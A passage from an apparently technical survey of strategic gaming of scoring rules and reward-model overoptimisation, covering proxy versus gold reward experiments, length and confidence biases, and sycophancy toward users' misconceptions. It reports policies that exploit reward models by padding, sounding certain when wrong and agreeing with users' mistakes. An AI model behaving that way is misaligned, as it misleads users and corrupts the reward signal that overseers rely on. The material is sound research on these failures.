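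*Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, 2025) models people who can either manipulate their score or improve. Improvement takes more effort but usually raises the score further, and only improvement makes an unqualified person qualified. Under the paper's assumptions, a firm that anticipates these responses sets a higher threshold than one that doesn't. Fewer unqualified people then get in by manipulation, and more people improve, unless improvement takes too much effort, in which case nobody improves at either threshold. But more qualified people manipulate their scores, because those just below the new threshold can easily get over it that way.

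The model assumes that everyone who chooses to improve becomes qualified, which makes a high threshold look better than it might be in practice. It also implies that lowering the threshold for a disadvantaged group to equalise acceptance rates, as some fairness rules require, can give members of that group less reason to improve.

### Weight divided by cost

Many scores have no threshold, and every extra point is worth something. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of features, where feature $i$ has weight $w_i$, and raising it by $a_i$ costs $\tfrac{1}{2}c_i a_i^2$. A person then chooses the changes that maximise

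$$\sum_i \left( w_i a_i - \tfrac{1}{2} c_i a_i^2 \right)$$

Increasing feature $i$ raises the score at a rate of $w_i$ per unit and the cost at a rate of $c_i a_i$ per unit, so the person stops where the two rates are equal, at $a_i = w_i/c_i$. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) uses this response to simulate loan applicants, with the same cost for every changeable feature.

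Suppose an essay scorer gives a weight of 0.6 to the use of evidence and 0.4 to length. Students can raise evidence by studying, at a cost of 3, and length by padding, at a cost of 0.5. They then raise evidence by 0.6/3 = 0.2 and length by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, so the score rises by 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.44. If studying improves the essay as much as it raises the score, and padding adds nothing, then 0.12 of this rise is improvement and 0.32 is gaming. Evidence rises much less than length, despite its larger weight, because its cost is six times as high.

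If the school board cuts the padding weight to 0.1, students pad by only 0.2 and the score rises by 0.14. Improvement still contributes 0.12, which is now 86% of the gain instead of 27%. But students study no more than before, because in this formula less padding doesn't make studying easier. If padding and studying competed for the same time, as in the multitask model, students would study more.

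The cut also makes the scorer less accurate for students who do not game, because longer essays among them are better on average, as in the original graded essays. Suppose the two features are uncorrelated, the features and true quality each have a variance of 1, and the weights that best predict quality are 0.6 and 0.4. The table gives the average squared error when no students game the scorer and when a random half do. In the second case, the board first subtracts the average unearned gain from everyone's score.

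| Padding weight | Score gain from responding | Of which improvement | Error, nobody responds | Error, half respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.480 | 0.506 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.490 | 0.498 |
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.570 | 0.570 |
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.640 | 0.640 |

When half the students respond, a small cut in the weight makes the scorer slightly more accurate, but the cut to 0.1 hurts accuracy more than the gaming did. If every student responded, they would all gain the same 0.32 from padding, and the board could subtract it without losing accuracy. Gaming hurts prediction in this example only because some students do it and others don't. The board might still prefer a weight of 0.1 to spare students the pointless work of padding.

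Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod (2020), in *Causal Strategic Linear Regression*, prove a general version of this trade-off. If people's responses are unrelated to their starting features, the squared error equals the error on the original population plus the error in predicting how the responses change outcomes, plus a constant. Reducing either of these two errors can increase the other.

The predictions also depend on the shape of the cost curve, which a scorer rarely knows. *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues, 2022) considers a pass mark and assumes that each extra unit of a feature costs as much as the last. People who need more points then put all their effort into the feature with the highest ratio of weight to cost. At the original weights, the ratio is 0.8 for padding and 0.2 for studying, so nobody studies. Once the padding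 weight falls below 0.1, everybody who responds studies instead.

### Why improvement requires causal knowledge

The essay example assumed that studying improves essays and padding does not. Past data may not be enough to establish this. In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020) imagine a software company that favours applicants who contribute to open-source projects. Contributing may make people better engineers, or better engineers may contribute more. The company's records could show the same correlation either way, but rewarding contributions produces better engineers only if contributing builds skill.

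Miller and colleagues define the improvement from a rule as average true quality after people respond to it, minus average true quality before. They prove that a reliable method for designing rules that produce improvement could also be used to discover causes. To learn whether contributions cause skill, one would apply the method to a case where people can change only their contributions. Contributions cause skill if the method finds a rule that produces improvement, and don't if it shows that no such rule exists. The proof assumes that changing a cause can always improve its effect. Good incentives are still possible, but designing them requires the same sort of evidence as establishing any other causal claim.

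A rule can still produce improvement by rewarding something that doesn't cause quality. An exam mark doesn't cause knowledge, but rewarding high marks leads to learning if studying is an easier way to get them than cheating. Miller and colleagues construct a mathematical example of this kind. Their definition of improvement is lenient because it requires only that average quality rises. The essay scorer with a padding weight of 0.4 meets it, although nearly three quarters of the gain in score comes from gaming.

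Shavit and colleagues point out that a scorer can get causal evidence by publishing different rules and observing the results. The school board could show one group of students no rule, reward a second group only for evidence, and reward a third only for length. With a weight of 1 on the rewarded feature, the second group would raise its use of evidence by a third of a unit, and its essays would improve by 0.2. The third group would pad its essays by two units without improving them. For a linear rule with $d$ visible features, $d+1$ groups are enough to estimate which weights improve outcomes most, even if the scorer doesn't know anyone's costs.

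This method needs new people for each trial, a trustworthy measure of the outcome, and an outcome that can be measured fairly soon. The scorer's predictions also get worse while the trials are running.

The scoring rule that improves outcomes most may not be the one that predicts them best. In an invented example from Shavit and colleagues, minivan drivers have fewer accidents because many of them are careful parents. A discount for minivans would reflect this pattern, but buying a minivan to get the discount would not make anyone a safer driver. Buying a new car does make people in the example drive more carefully, because they want to protect it. A discount for car owners would therefore improve driving, but it would be too generous to existing owners who drive no better than before.

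### Refitting the scorer after people respond

Scorers often deal with gaming by refitting the model on new data. People then respond to the new model, which changes the data again. Perdomo and colleagues call predictions *performative* if they affect what they predict. For example, a bank that considers a borrower risky may charge more interest, which makes default more likely.

They call a rule *stable* if it is the best fit to the data that result from using it, so that refitting leaves it unchanged. A rule is *optimal* if it has the lowest error of any rule once people have responded. The two can differ. Suppose the school board keeps the weight on evidence at 0.6 and refits only the padding weight, again with half the students responding. At a weight of 0.4, the responders pad by 0.8, which makes length weaker evidence of quality, and the refitted weight is 0.345. Students then pad less,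 so the next weight is 0.357, and the weight eventually settles at about 0.355. The optimal weight is about 0.33. Refitting doesn't reach it because each refit treats the current amount of padding as fixed, although a lower weight would reduce it.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated refitting converges to a single stable rule if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data can shift for a given change in the rule, $\gamma$ is the minimum curvature of the error as the rule's parameters change, and $\beta$ limits how quickly the slope of the error can change with the parameters or the data. People's responses must be weak compared with how firmly the data determine the best rule, or refitting may never settle. For example, if drivers avoid a road when congestion is forecast and crowd onto it when the forecast is clear, a forecast refitted each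 day to the previous day's traffic can alternate between the two forever.

They also simulated refitting using the records of 18,357 borrowers, who could change three of their ten features. Refitting settled within a few rounds when the borrowers responded weakly and failed to settle when they responded strongly. A recent survey, *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), gives the same condition and notes that convergence is not guaranteed if any assumption fails. Neural networks generally lack the curvature that the theorem requires, so it doesn't cover refitting a reward model on a policy's latest outputs.

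Refitting a scorer until it stops changing does not necessarily solve the problem of gaming. Perdomo and colleagues show that such stable rules are close to the optimal ones when people's responses are weak enough. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that, for some problems with stronger responses, the only stable rule has the highest error of any rule. This can happen even when responses are weak enough for refitting to converge.

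### Keeping the rule secret

The models so far assume that people know the rule. Hardt and colleagues note that fear of gaming is a common reason for keeping rules secret, especially in credit scoring. They object that rules leak, that outsiders can often work them out from past decisions, and that regulations sometimes require disclosure. They accept that some scorers may need secrecy to remain accurate.

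Shavit and colleagues argue that secrecy can prevent improvement as well as gaming. If a driving course makes people safer, an insurer that offers a discount for taking it should want every new driver to know about the discount. The argument for secrecy is therefore strongest for features like essay length, which are easy to change and do not affect the target.

People may now ask a language model to guess what a hidden rule rewards. Xie, Rauch and Zhang (2025), in *How Strategic Agents Respond*, simulated this with 1,000 artificial applicants in each of five settings. They asked three of OpenAI's models how each applicant should divide their effort, without revealing the scoring rule. They compared the resulting gain in score, on a scale from 0 to 1, with the gain from a response calculated from the rule.

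| Setting | Calculated from the rule | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 0.273 | 0.212 | 0.160 | 0.312 |
| Personal income | 0.023 | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.014 |
| Law school | 0.081 | 0.072 | 0.078 | 0.083 |
| Loan approval | 0.095 | 0.010 | 0.007 | 0.002 |
| Public assistance | 0.215 | 0.219 | 0.220 | 0.179 |

In hiring, law school and public assistance, at least one model that had not seen the rule did as well as the calculation that used it. The calculated response is an approximation, so a model could beat it. On loans, the models' advice was almost useless. The calculated response put most of the effort into taking out more real estate loans, which the researchers treated as having no effect on creditworthiness. GPT-5 put almost no effort there and recommended lower debt and less use of credit lines. This suggests that secrecy gives less protection to obvious features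 than to the odd ones a fitted model picks up, though this is only one case and no real applicants took part.

The simulation is less informative about whether the advice led to improvement, because the applicants' "true" qualifications also came from a fitted model. GPT-5's loan advice lowered true qualifications by 0.002 when that model was the same simple model as the scoring rule, but raised them by 0.092 when it was a neural network.

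## Experiments in which the true score is known

To find out whether and when the target falls with an actual reward model, researchers have to measure the target repeatedly as a policy's reward score rises, which is expensive with human ratings. In *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a project on simulating human feedback, crowdworkers' ratings of one model's answers to 805 instructions cost $242. At that price, a curve with 50 points would cost about $12,000. According to *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), this expense is why nearly all studies of overoptimisation have used synthetic targets.

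### A reward model in place of the human

Gao and colleagues introduced the design that most later experiments follow. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which OpenAI had built for InstructGPT, and treated its score as the true score. A policy wrote pairs of answers to a broad range of instructions, and this *gold* model labelled the answer it scored higher as the better one, which gave 100,000 comparisons. The researchers fitted smaller *proxy* reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised policies against each proxy, using best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and recorded the gold score along the way without using it in the optimisation.

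The table shows some of the answers that best-of-n selected with a 12-million-parameter proxy for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" On the gold scale, 0 is the initial policy's average and each unit is one standard deviation.

| Answers drawn | Selected answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
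| 100 | A description of a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 10,000 | A definition of a bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A definition of a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy scores the tornado much higher than the sponge. Gold scores on single questions are erratic, as they are here, but their average over many questions follows a smooth curve.

### Two curves and their peaks

Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit the average gold score:

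$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d)$$

The coefficient $a$ sets how fast the gold score rises early on, and $b$ sets how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. Both differ between methods and may depend on the proxy's size and data.

For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is $a - 2bd$, so the gold score peaks at $d = a/2b$, where it equals $a^2/4b$. If $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when $d = 2.5$, a KL divergence of 6.25. Best-of-n reaches this point with about 1,400 answers. The gold score stays close to its peak over a wide range of $n$, and is 1.18 for 100 answers and 1.16 for 60,000. Stopping at 100 answers would therefore lower the gold score only slightly and save most of the computation.

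For reinforcement learning, the slope is $a - b - b\ln d$, which is zero at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$, where the gold score is $b$ times $d$. With invented values of $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.2$, the gold score peaks at 0.90 when $d = 4.5$, a KL divergence of about 20. It also declines more gradually than under best-of-n, returning to its starting level at 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence rather than four times.

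Gao and colleagues chose these formulas by trying several, not by deriving them from a theory. The one for reinforcement learning can't hold near the origin, where its slope is infinite. But the best-of-n formula predicted new results well. They settled on it using data for up to 1,000 answers (a KL divergence of about 6) before running the experiment with up to 60,000 (a KL divergence of about 10).

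The two methods look more alike when compared at the same proxy score instead of the same KL divergence. In this comparison, reinforcement learning has a larger gap between proxy and gold scores at first, but reaches a higher gold peak. Gao and colleagues attribute the $b$ term mostly to extremal error, in which the policy moves to kinds of answers where the proxy is unreliable. They think their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and warn that the curves may not hold for models that can.

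### What moved the peak in 2022

All of these results date from 2022 and used GPT-3 models, mostly with a policy of 1.2 billion parameters. Larger proxies gave better gold scores. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly with the logarithm of the proxy's size. For reinforcement learning, one value of $a$ fitted every proxy, and only $b$ fell as the proxies grew. In the worked example, halving $b$ to 0.1 doubles the peak gold score to 2.5 and moves the peak to a KL divergence of 25. Reaching that divergence with best-of-n would take about 200 billion answers.

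More preference data also helped, but only above a threshold. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance, which gives a test loss of 0.693. Adding new comparisons lowered the loss more than repeating old ones. One pass through 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686, four passes through the same 2,000 gave 0.684, and one pass through 8,000 gave 0.655.

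Gao and colleagues were surprised that the larger policy did not overoptimise more than the smaller one. The larger policy started from a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation, but both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. They compared only two policy sizes, 1.2 and 6 billion parameters.

The result about the KL penalty gives the most reason to question standard practice. With a penalty, the policy reached a higher proxy score at a given KL divergence, but its gold score at that divergence was no better. The penalty made training settle at an earlier point on the same curve of gold score against KL divergence, much as stopping early would. Gao and colleagues caution that this result could be sensitive to the training settings. The result is compatible with the experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues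 in which training with a penalty did better than training without one, because stopping early helps when training would otherwise continue past the peak in the true score.

They also used their curve to estimate how much it would help to refit the reward model on new labels during training. If each of $k$ rounds covers a distance of $d/k$ and starts on a fresh curve, the final gold score rises by $b\,d \ln k$. A second round adds 0.69 times $bd$, while a tenth adds only 0.11 times $bd$. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports that Wolf and colleagues (2025) did find that overoptimisation shrinks over repeated rounds, with diminishing gains.

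### Optimisation without a separate reward model

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains a policy on annotators' choices without fitting a reward model first. It rearranges the formula for the optimal KL-penalised policy and uses $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one as the answer's reward. Training adjusts the policy until these implicit rewards reproduce the annotators' choices.

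Overoptimisation can occur even when the proxy is removed. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested DPO and two related methods on summarising Reddit posts, using three sizes of policy and seven penalty strengths. The target was GPT-4's preference between the policies' summaries and the ones in the dataset. The policies' win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With loose penalties, policies did best after training on only 25% of the data and then got worse.

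Gao's curve for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$, which is essentially the best-of-n curve, fitted them about as well as Gao's reinforcement learning curve did. The data are therefore stronger evidence that win rates rise and then fall than that either formula is correct.

The policy with 1 billion parameters began to overoptimise almost immediately, while the one with 6.9 billion was less prone to it. This need not contradict Gao and colleagues, because in DPO the same network is both the policy and the implicit reward model, so enlarging it changes both.

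### Selecting answers after training

Developers can also apply best-of-n to a finished model and adjust $n$ at any time. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) present a theorem that allows four patterns in the target as $n$ increases: steady improvement, a rise then a fall, a fall then a rise, and steady decline.

The theorem is stated for any bounded, non-negative target, which is too general. The buggy scorer in the earlier table of rare errors is a counterexample, since its expected target rises, falls and then rises again, even if the target is capped at a very large value. The conclusion holds for best-of-n if average quality changes direction at most once as the proxy score increases. A single peak is still a reasonable working assumption for many proxies, but it isn't guaranteed.

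The experiments used a gold model fitted to human preferences and proxy models with 44 million parameters each. The proxies were trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, in some runs with 25% label noise to imitate disagreement among annotators. Each proxy then scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. In some runs, the gold score showed the familiar rise and fall as selection increased. Where a proxy disagreed with the gold model throughout, the original policy with no selection did best.

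### How much more data buys

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They prove that if gold scores are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the gain in gold score is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence allowed, $M$ the number of comparisons and $p$ the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, moving the policy further cannot raise this ceiling, because the data contain too little information about which answers are good.

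The researchers tested the predicted growth with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters from the Qwen3 family, and training sets of between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\ln M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, while a straight line in $M$ explained 57%. On the fitted curve, half of the improvement between 600 and 300,000 comparisons occurs by about 10,000. The pattern held when the researchers added enough noise to reverse a third of the labels.

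The exact form is less certain than that fit suggests, because a curve in plain $\ln M$ explained 99.0%. The experiment increased the amount of data by adding prompts, each with 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered only two prompts. Some of the benefit of more data may come from the variety of prompts and not from the number of comparisons.

### More accurate graders that train worse policies

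Gao and colleagues suspected that two proxies with the same test loss would be equally robust to optimisation, whatever their size and data, and found weak evidence for this. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) later cast doubt on this, finding only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy. Reward models of similar accuracy led to policies of different quality.

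Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found that a more accurate judge can train a worse policy. They used language models as judges of creative writing. The gold judge was a 32-billion-parameter model fitted to readers' votes on Reddit stories. Smaller judges learned from its labels and then trained policies through repeated rounds of DPO on fresh stories. Some judges named the better story immediately, while others wrote out their reasoning first. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often at every size, but in seven of eight matched comparisons, the judges that answered immediately trained policies with a higher peak gold rating. One reasoning judge trained a better policy at 79.2% accuracy than it did after further training raised its accuracy to 82.3%.

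The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning may not be the cause. Either way, accuracy on a fixed set of stories is a poor guide to which judge to train against.

Making the judge larger generally helped, even when it was already larger than the policy. The effect of policy size was less reassuring than Gao and colleagues found in 2022. Under a reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 130 of training and the 4-billion one at about step 320, while smaller policies were still near their best at the end, around step 460. However, the 2022 study compared peaks by KL divergence rather than by training step, and a larger policy might reach the same divergence in fewer steps.

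### Plateaus and hidden failures

The gold score does not always fall. Wang, Du and colleagues trained policies of 1 to 2 billion parameters against proxies of similar size, with the average of two 8-billion-parameter reward models as the gold score. They put proxy and gold scores on a common scale and calculated the share of the proxy's gain that the gold score did not match:

$$1 - \frac{\Delta_{\text{gold}}}{\Delta_{\text{proxy}}}$$

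After 600 training steps, this share was between 41% and 66%, depending on the models. But the gold score mostly levelled off and never fell more than 0.10 standard deviations below its peak. The gap between score and target therefore grew without much overoptimisation in the strict sense.

Wang, Du and colleagues attribute the plateau to the KL penalty. When they loosened it in an exploratory run, the gold score fell by 0.067 from its peak, compared with at most 0.007 in runs with tighter penalties. That fits the 2022 finding that a penalty works by limiting how far the policy moves. A penalty can also stop the policy too soon. In one of Raychev and colleagues' experiments, the loosest of five settings gave the highest gold rating, so the tighter ones prevented some real improvement.

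A single gold score can also rise while something important gets worse. *CriticHack* (2026) examines robots trained on a visual reward model, where researchers can read the true outcome from the simulator's state. Task success rose during optimisation, but one kind of failure became more common, which a curve of average success alone would not have shown.

### Checking the curves against people

The main objection to the design is that most of these targets, though not the simulator, are themselves learned models and can be wrong. On the riddle, for example, the gold model gave the pothole a score of 0.55 and the correct answer, the sponge, only 0.48.

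If a gold model makes a mistake and the proxy copies it, the proxy counts as accurate, and a policy that exploits the mistake appears to improve. For instance, if both models overrate long answers, padding raises the gold score too. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want. Shared errors would make the gold curve look better than a curve of human judgements, and probably peak later.

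Models from the same family might be especially likely to share errors. Wang, Du and colleagues found that proxies rated policies from their own family about 0.1 standard deviations too highly, relative to the gold score. But optimisation did not exploit a related proxy more than an unrelated one. This is only partly reassuring, since the two gold models came from the same families as the proxies. Judges from an unrelated family agreed with the gold score on 85% to 86% of test pairs.

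Raychev and colleagues' check worked less well. Their gold judge answered immediately, as did the judges that seemed to train the best policies, so it may have shared their biases. In one setting, the best policy had a high gold rating even though 94% of its stories began with the same line. A different, much larger judge compared stories from the two kinds of training and chose those the gold judge favoured in 42 of 80 cases, close to the 40 expected by chance.

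Two studies with human raters give better evidence that the decline is real. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), which predates the gold-model design, used human judgments both to train the reward model and to evaluate the results. The researchers optimised policies against the reward model to varying degrees and asked labelers to compare the policies' summaries with reference summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but labelers liked them less and less as optimisation increased, and eventually the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with human preferences.

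*AlpacaFarm* found the same rise and fall when crowdworkers supplied the preferences and judged the final answers. When models replaced the crowdworkers, a group of 13 varied simulated annotators, with a quarter of their training labels flipped at random, reproduced the decline. A single GPT-4 annotator did not, and its results suggested that much more optimisation was safe. Yet it agreed with the majority of human raters 65% of the time, about as often as another human did (66%). A model can therefore match people on individual comparisons and still be misleading about the effect of further optimisation.

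*AlpacaFarm* suggests that GPT-4's consistency may have been responsible, because people's inconsistent labels produce a worse reward model. But inconsistent labels aren't necessary for the gold score to fall, since it fell in Gao's experiments even though the gold model's labels were perfectly consistent.

Neither study fitted Gao's formulas to the human results. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (Choi, Nam and Lee, 2026) comes closer, using summaries, translations and stories that several people had rated. In some tests, one person's rating served as the proxy and the average of the others as the target. The researchers steadily increased the weight of items with high proxy scores and tracked the human target. They prove that, for small changes, the gain is approximately $Ad + Bd^2$, which is the best-of-n formula with $B$ in place of $-b$.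 If the target has a standard deviation of 1, $A$ is $\sqrt{2}$ times the correlation between proxy and target, so a correlation of 0.71 gives the slope of 1 in the worked example.

Coefficients estimated from 30% of the items predicted the human gain on the other 70% better than the correlation alone did. But the test stopped at a KL divergence of 0.10, about half the divergence that comes from picking the better of two answers. Most smooth curves look quadratic over such a short distance, so the result supports the early part of Gao's curve but doesn't test the peak.

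## Experiments that isolate the exploited features

A curve of gold scores can show that the target fell while the reward rose, but not which features earned the extra reward. Trained policies often write longer answers, for example, but this doesn't prove that the reward model rewards length itself, since the policies may have learned to include more information. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) argue in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, that a symptom alone doesn't identify the mechanism behind it.

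### Editing, banding and training on one feature

The most direct method is to change one feature of an answer and score it again. If padding an answer raises its score, the reward model favours padding. Changing only one feature is difficult because researchers usually have a language model do the rewriting, and it may also alter the tone or introduce mistakes. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) shows one way to limit this problem. One of its instructions makes an answer vague, and another makes it specific again at roughly the same length, so both versions have been through a rewriter.

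A second method, banding, compares answers that have the same amount of the feature. Suppose 80% of a policy's answers are short and score 0, and the other 20% are long and score 1. After training, 80% are long, and answers in both bands score 0.02 more than before. The average score rises from 0.2 to 0.82, but only 0.02 of this gain, about 3%, comes from higher scores at the same length. The rest comes from writing long answers more often. Banding doesn't require rewriting answers, but it can't separate length from whatever usually comes with it. If better answers need more words, banding counts their improvement as an effect of length.

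Researchers can also replace the reward model with a formula that measures only the feature, train a policy on that formula, and see how much of the usual improvement this reproduces. The result shows how much improvement can come from optimising the feature alone, but not what the original reward model rewarded.

### Length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, used both banding and length-only training. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three sets of preferences: human comparisons of answers to general questions (WebGPT), upvotes on answers to technical questions (Stack), and artificially generated preferences about conversations (RLCD). Each band was 20 tokens wide. The length-only reward was

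$$1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}}{L} - 1\right|$$

where $L$ is a chosen length, such as 156 tokens for WebGPT. An answer of 78 tokens earns 0.5 whatever it contains.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before and after ordinary training (tokens) | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Gain in reward | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Share of gain within length bands | 2% | 53% | 27% |
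| Win rate, trained on the reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate, trained on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate, longest of eight answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The win rates compare the trained model with the model before training, as judged by AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators. The 2% figure is less certain than it looks, because training lengthened the WebGPT answers so much that few length bands contained answers from both before and after. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the answers shorter, the share was 15%.

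Training on length alone did about as well as training on the reward model in all three cases. The judges were language models that may share the reward model's bias towards long answers, but such a bias can't fully explain the result. On WebGPT, the length-only policy's answers averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of comparisons, while picking the longest of eight answers raised the average to 141 tokens but won only 48%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty ruled out repetitive filler, so the policy could lengthen its answers only by making them more descriptive. Without the penalty, the answers grew to 167 tokens and the win rate fell to 53%.

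The preference data favoured length only slightly. The longer answer was preferred in 56% of WebGPT comparisons, 60% of Stack's and 63% of RLCD's. Yet among eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between length and reward was 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 respectively. A high correlation means that little else moved the score consistently, though the length bonus itself could be small. The WebGPT reward model agreed with people on only 61.5% of comparisons, and when it was confidently wrong, it had usually picked the longer answer.

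These reward models are now old. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested four reward models close to the state of the art and an older one based on DeBERTa. They used school maths problems, where a correct answer can be made longer and stay correct. For each problem, they compared an incorrect answer with a concise correct answer (171 words on average) and with a wordier version of the same correct answer (477 words on average). If length doesn't affect its scores, a reward model should pick the correct answer equally often in both comparisons.

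None of the five did. The DeBERTa model was no better than chance with the concise answers, but usually picked the correct answer when it was wordy. Because the researchers lengthened only correct answers, the bias made this model look more accurate than it was. Several of the newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a wordy correct one. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and apparently overcorrected.

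The newer biases also seem weaker. Fein and colleagues had the five reward models score 64 answers to each of several hundred general prompts, and the correlation between length and reward within a prompt averaged 0.10 in absolute value. That is far below the 2023 figure of 0.55, though the prompts and policies differ, so the comparison doesn't directly measure progress.

### When longer answers are better

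One objection is that people often want longer answers. A technical answer with a worked example is more useful than one without, and a reward model that ignored length would not capture this difference. Singhal and colleagues accept that optimising for length may be legitimate when longer answers contain more information, as they did in the school board's original essays.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, call a feature *spurious* if the average true reward doesn't depend on it once the prompt and the other features are fixed. Word count would be spurious if answers to the same prompt with the same facts, clarity and tone were equally good on average at any length. But if a researcher leaves clarity off the list of features, length may still predict quality and so count as relevant. Preference comparisons alone can't show whether length is spurious, because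 many different reward functions explain them equally well.

The methods can give opposite results for the same model. The rewards from one of Fein and colleagues' newer models correlated positively with length (0.27) across a varied set of test answers, but the model penalised wordiness in the maths experiment. Both results can be true if the longer answers in the varied set were often better for other reasons. A positive correlation is therefore poor evidence of a bias towards length, and a developer who removed the correlation could worsen an existing bias against length.

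Fein and colleagues' standard is that length should not change the reward when correctness is the same, and in particular should not lead a model to pick a wrong answer over a right one. This answers the objection for maths problems. The standard is harder to apply to advice or creative writing, where quality is harder to hold fixed, so the objection still partly applies there. It applies most to the banding results, because some of the 98% of WebGPT's reward gain that came from longer answers may have been real improvement.

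### Layout, position and confidence

Formatting raises the same problem, since longer answers usually have more paragraphs. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) therefore treats the number of paragraph breaks as a possible bias separate from length in characters.

The order of options is easier to isolate because moving an option doesn't change its content. Fein and colleagues moved the correct answer to multiple-choice questions between positions A and D, and also placed it first or last in running text. All five reward models were sensitive to position, with differences of 2% to 28%. The writing style of particular language models mattered less. The correlation between reward and how typical an answer was of a given language model averaged about 0.1 in magnitude, though it reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some pairs of models.

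Expressions of doubt had a larger effect. When the researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before correct answers and changed nothing else, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. All five models also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it was hedged this way. People may reasonably prefer a direct answer if it is correct, but there is no good reason to prefer a direct wrong answer. This preference rewards a policy for sounding certain when it isn't.

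### Agreement with the user

*Sycophancy* is the tendency of an AI system to seek approval in unwanted ways, such as endorsing a user's mistake. It became widely known in April 2025, when OpenAI rolled back a sycophantic update to GPT-4o. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for its origin in the preference data. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and whether the answer matched the user's beliefs. They then fitted a regression to predict from these features which answer the annotators had chosen.

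The regression correctly predicted which answer annotators would choose in 71.3% of new pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. With the other features held fixed, no single feature changed the probability that annotators would choose an answer by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but the annotators also favoured truthful answers.

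Sharma and colleagues next tested the reward model used to train Claude 2, using prompts that stated each of 266 common misconceptions as the user's belief. The reward model scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. This comparison doesn't isolate agreement, because the bare correction gave no explanation and the agreeing answer was the best-scoring of 4,096 attempts. The agreeing answer usually scored below corrections that explained the mistake, but it scored above them 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions.

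Optimising against this reward model had mixed effects. Picking the best of up to 32 answers made the policy less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake, but during reinforcement learning the policy became more likely to repeat mistakes and to tailor its feedback to the user's tastes. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so the reward model can't have been its only source.

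Fein and colleagues repeated the test on their five reward models, using only questions that each model answered correctly when the user made no suggestion. They then added a suggestion to the prompt and recorded how often the reward model scored the suggested answer highest.

| Reward model | Agrees when the user is wrong | Agrees when the user is right |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |
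| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
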